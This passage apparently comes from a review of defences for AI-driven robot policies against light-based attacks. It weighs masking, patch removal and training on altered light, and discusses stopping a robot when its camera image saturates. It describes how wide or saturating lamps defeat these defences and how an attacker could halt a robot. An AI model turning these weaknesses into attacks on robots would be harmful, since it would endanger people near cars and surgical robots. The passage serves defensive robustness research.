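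Masking relies on a small mask covering everything the attacker has changed, which is impossible when the light is wide. If a lamp lights half of the table, the mask has to hide that half, and automatic exposure can change the unlit half too. Removing a patch fails for the same reason. None of VLAGuard's tests used a coloured lamp.

Training on altered light is the more promising approach, and ChromaGuard's results show that it can work with a real lamp. Watanabe and colleagues chose its brightness range to avoid completely white or black images, so the training does not cover a light that saturates most of the sensor. More training would not recover details that the camera never recorded. Yin and Zhang also say that software alone cannot overcome severe saturation, and suggest adding depth or touch sensors.

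A blinding light is easy to detect because a robot can count the saturated pixels, which are those at their maximum value. A moderate coloured light is harder to distinguish from ordinary lighting, but it leaves more information for a well-trained policy to use. A robot could therefore rely on its training to handle moderate light and stop when too much of the image is saturated.

That rule would also stop the robot in low sun, and stopping is not always safe. An arm above an empty table can usually wait, but a car in fast traffic or a surgical robot with a needle in tissue may need another way to finish its movement. An attacker who only wants to halt the robot would still succeed by shining a bright light at it.
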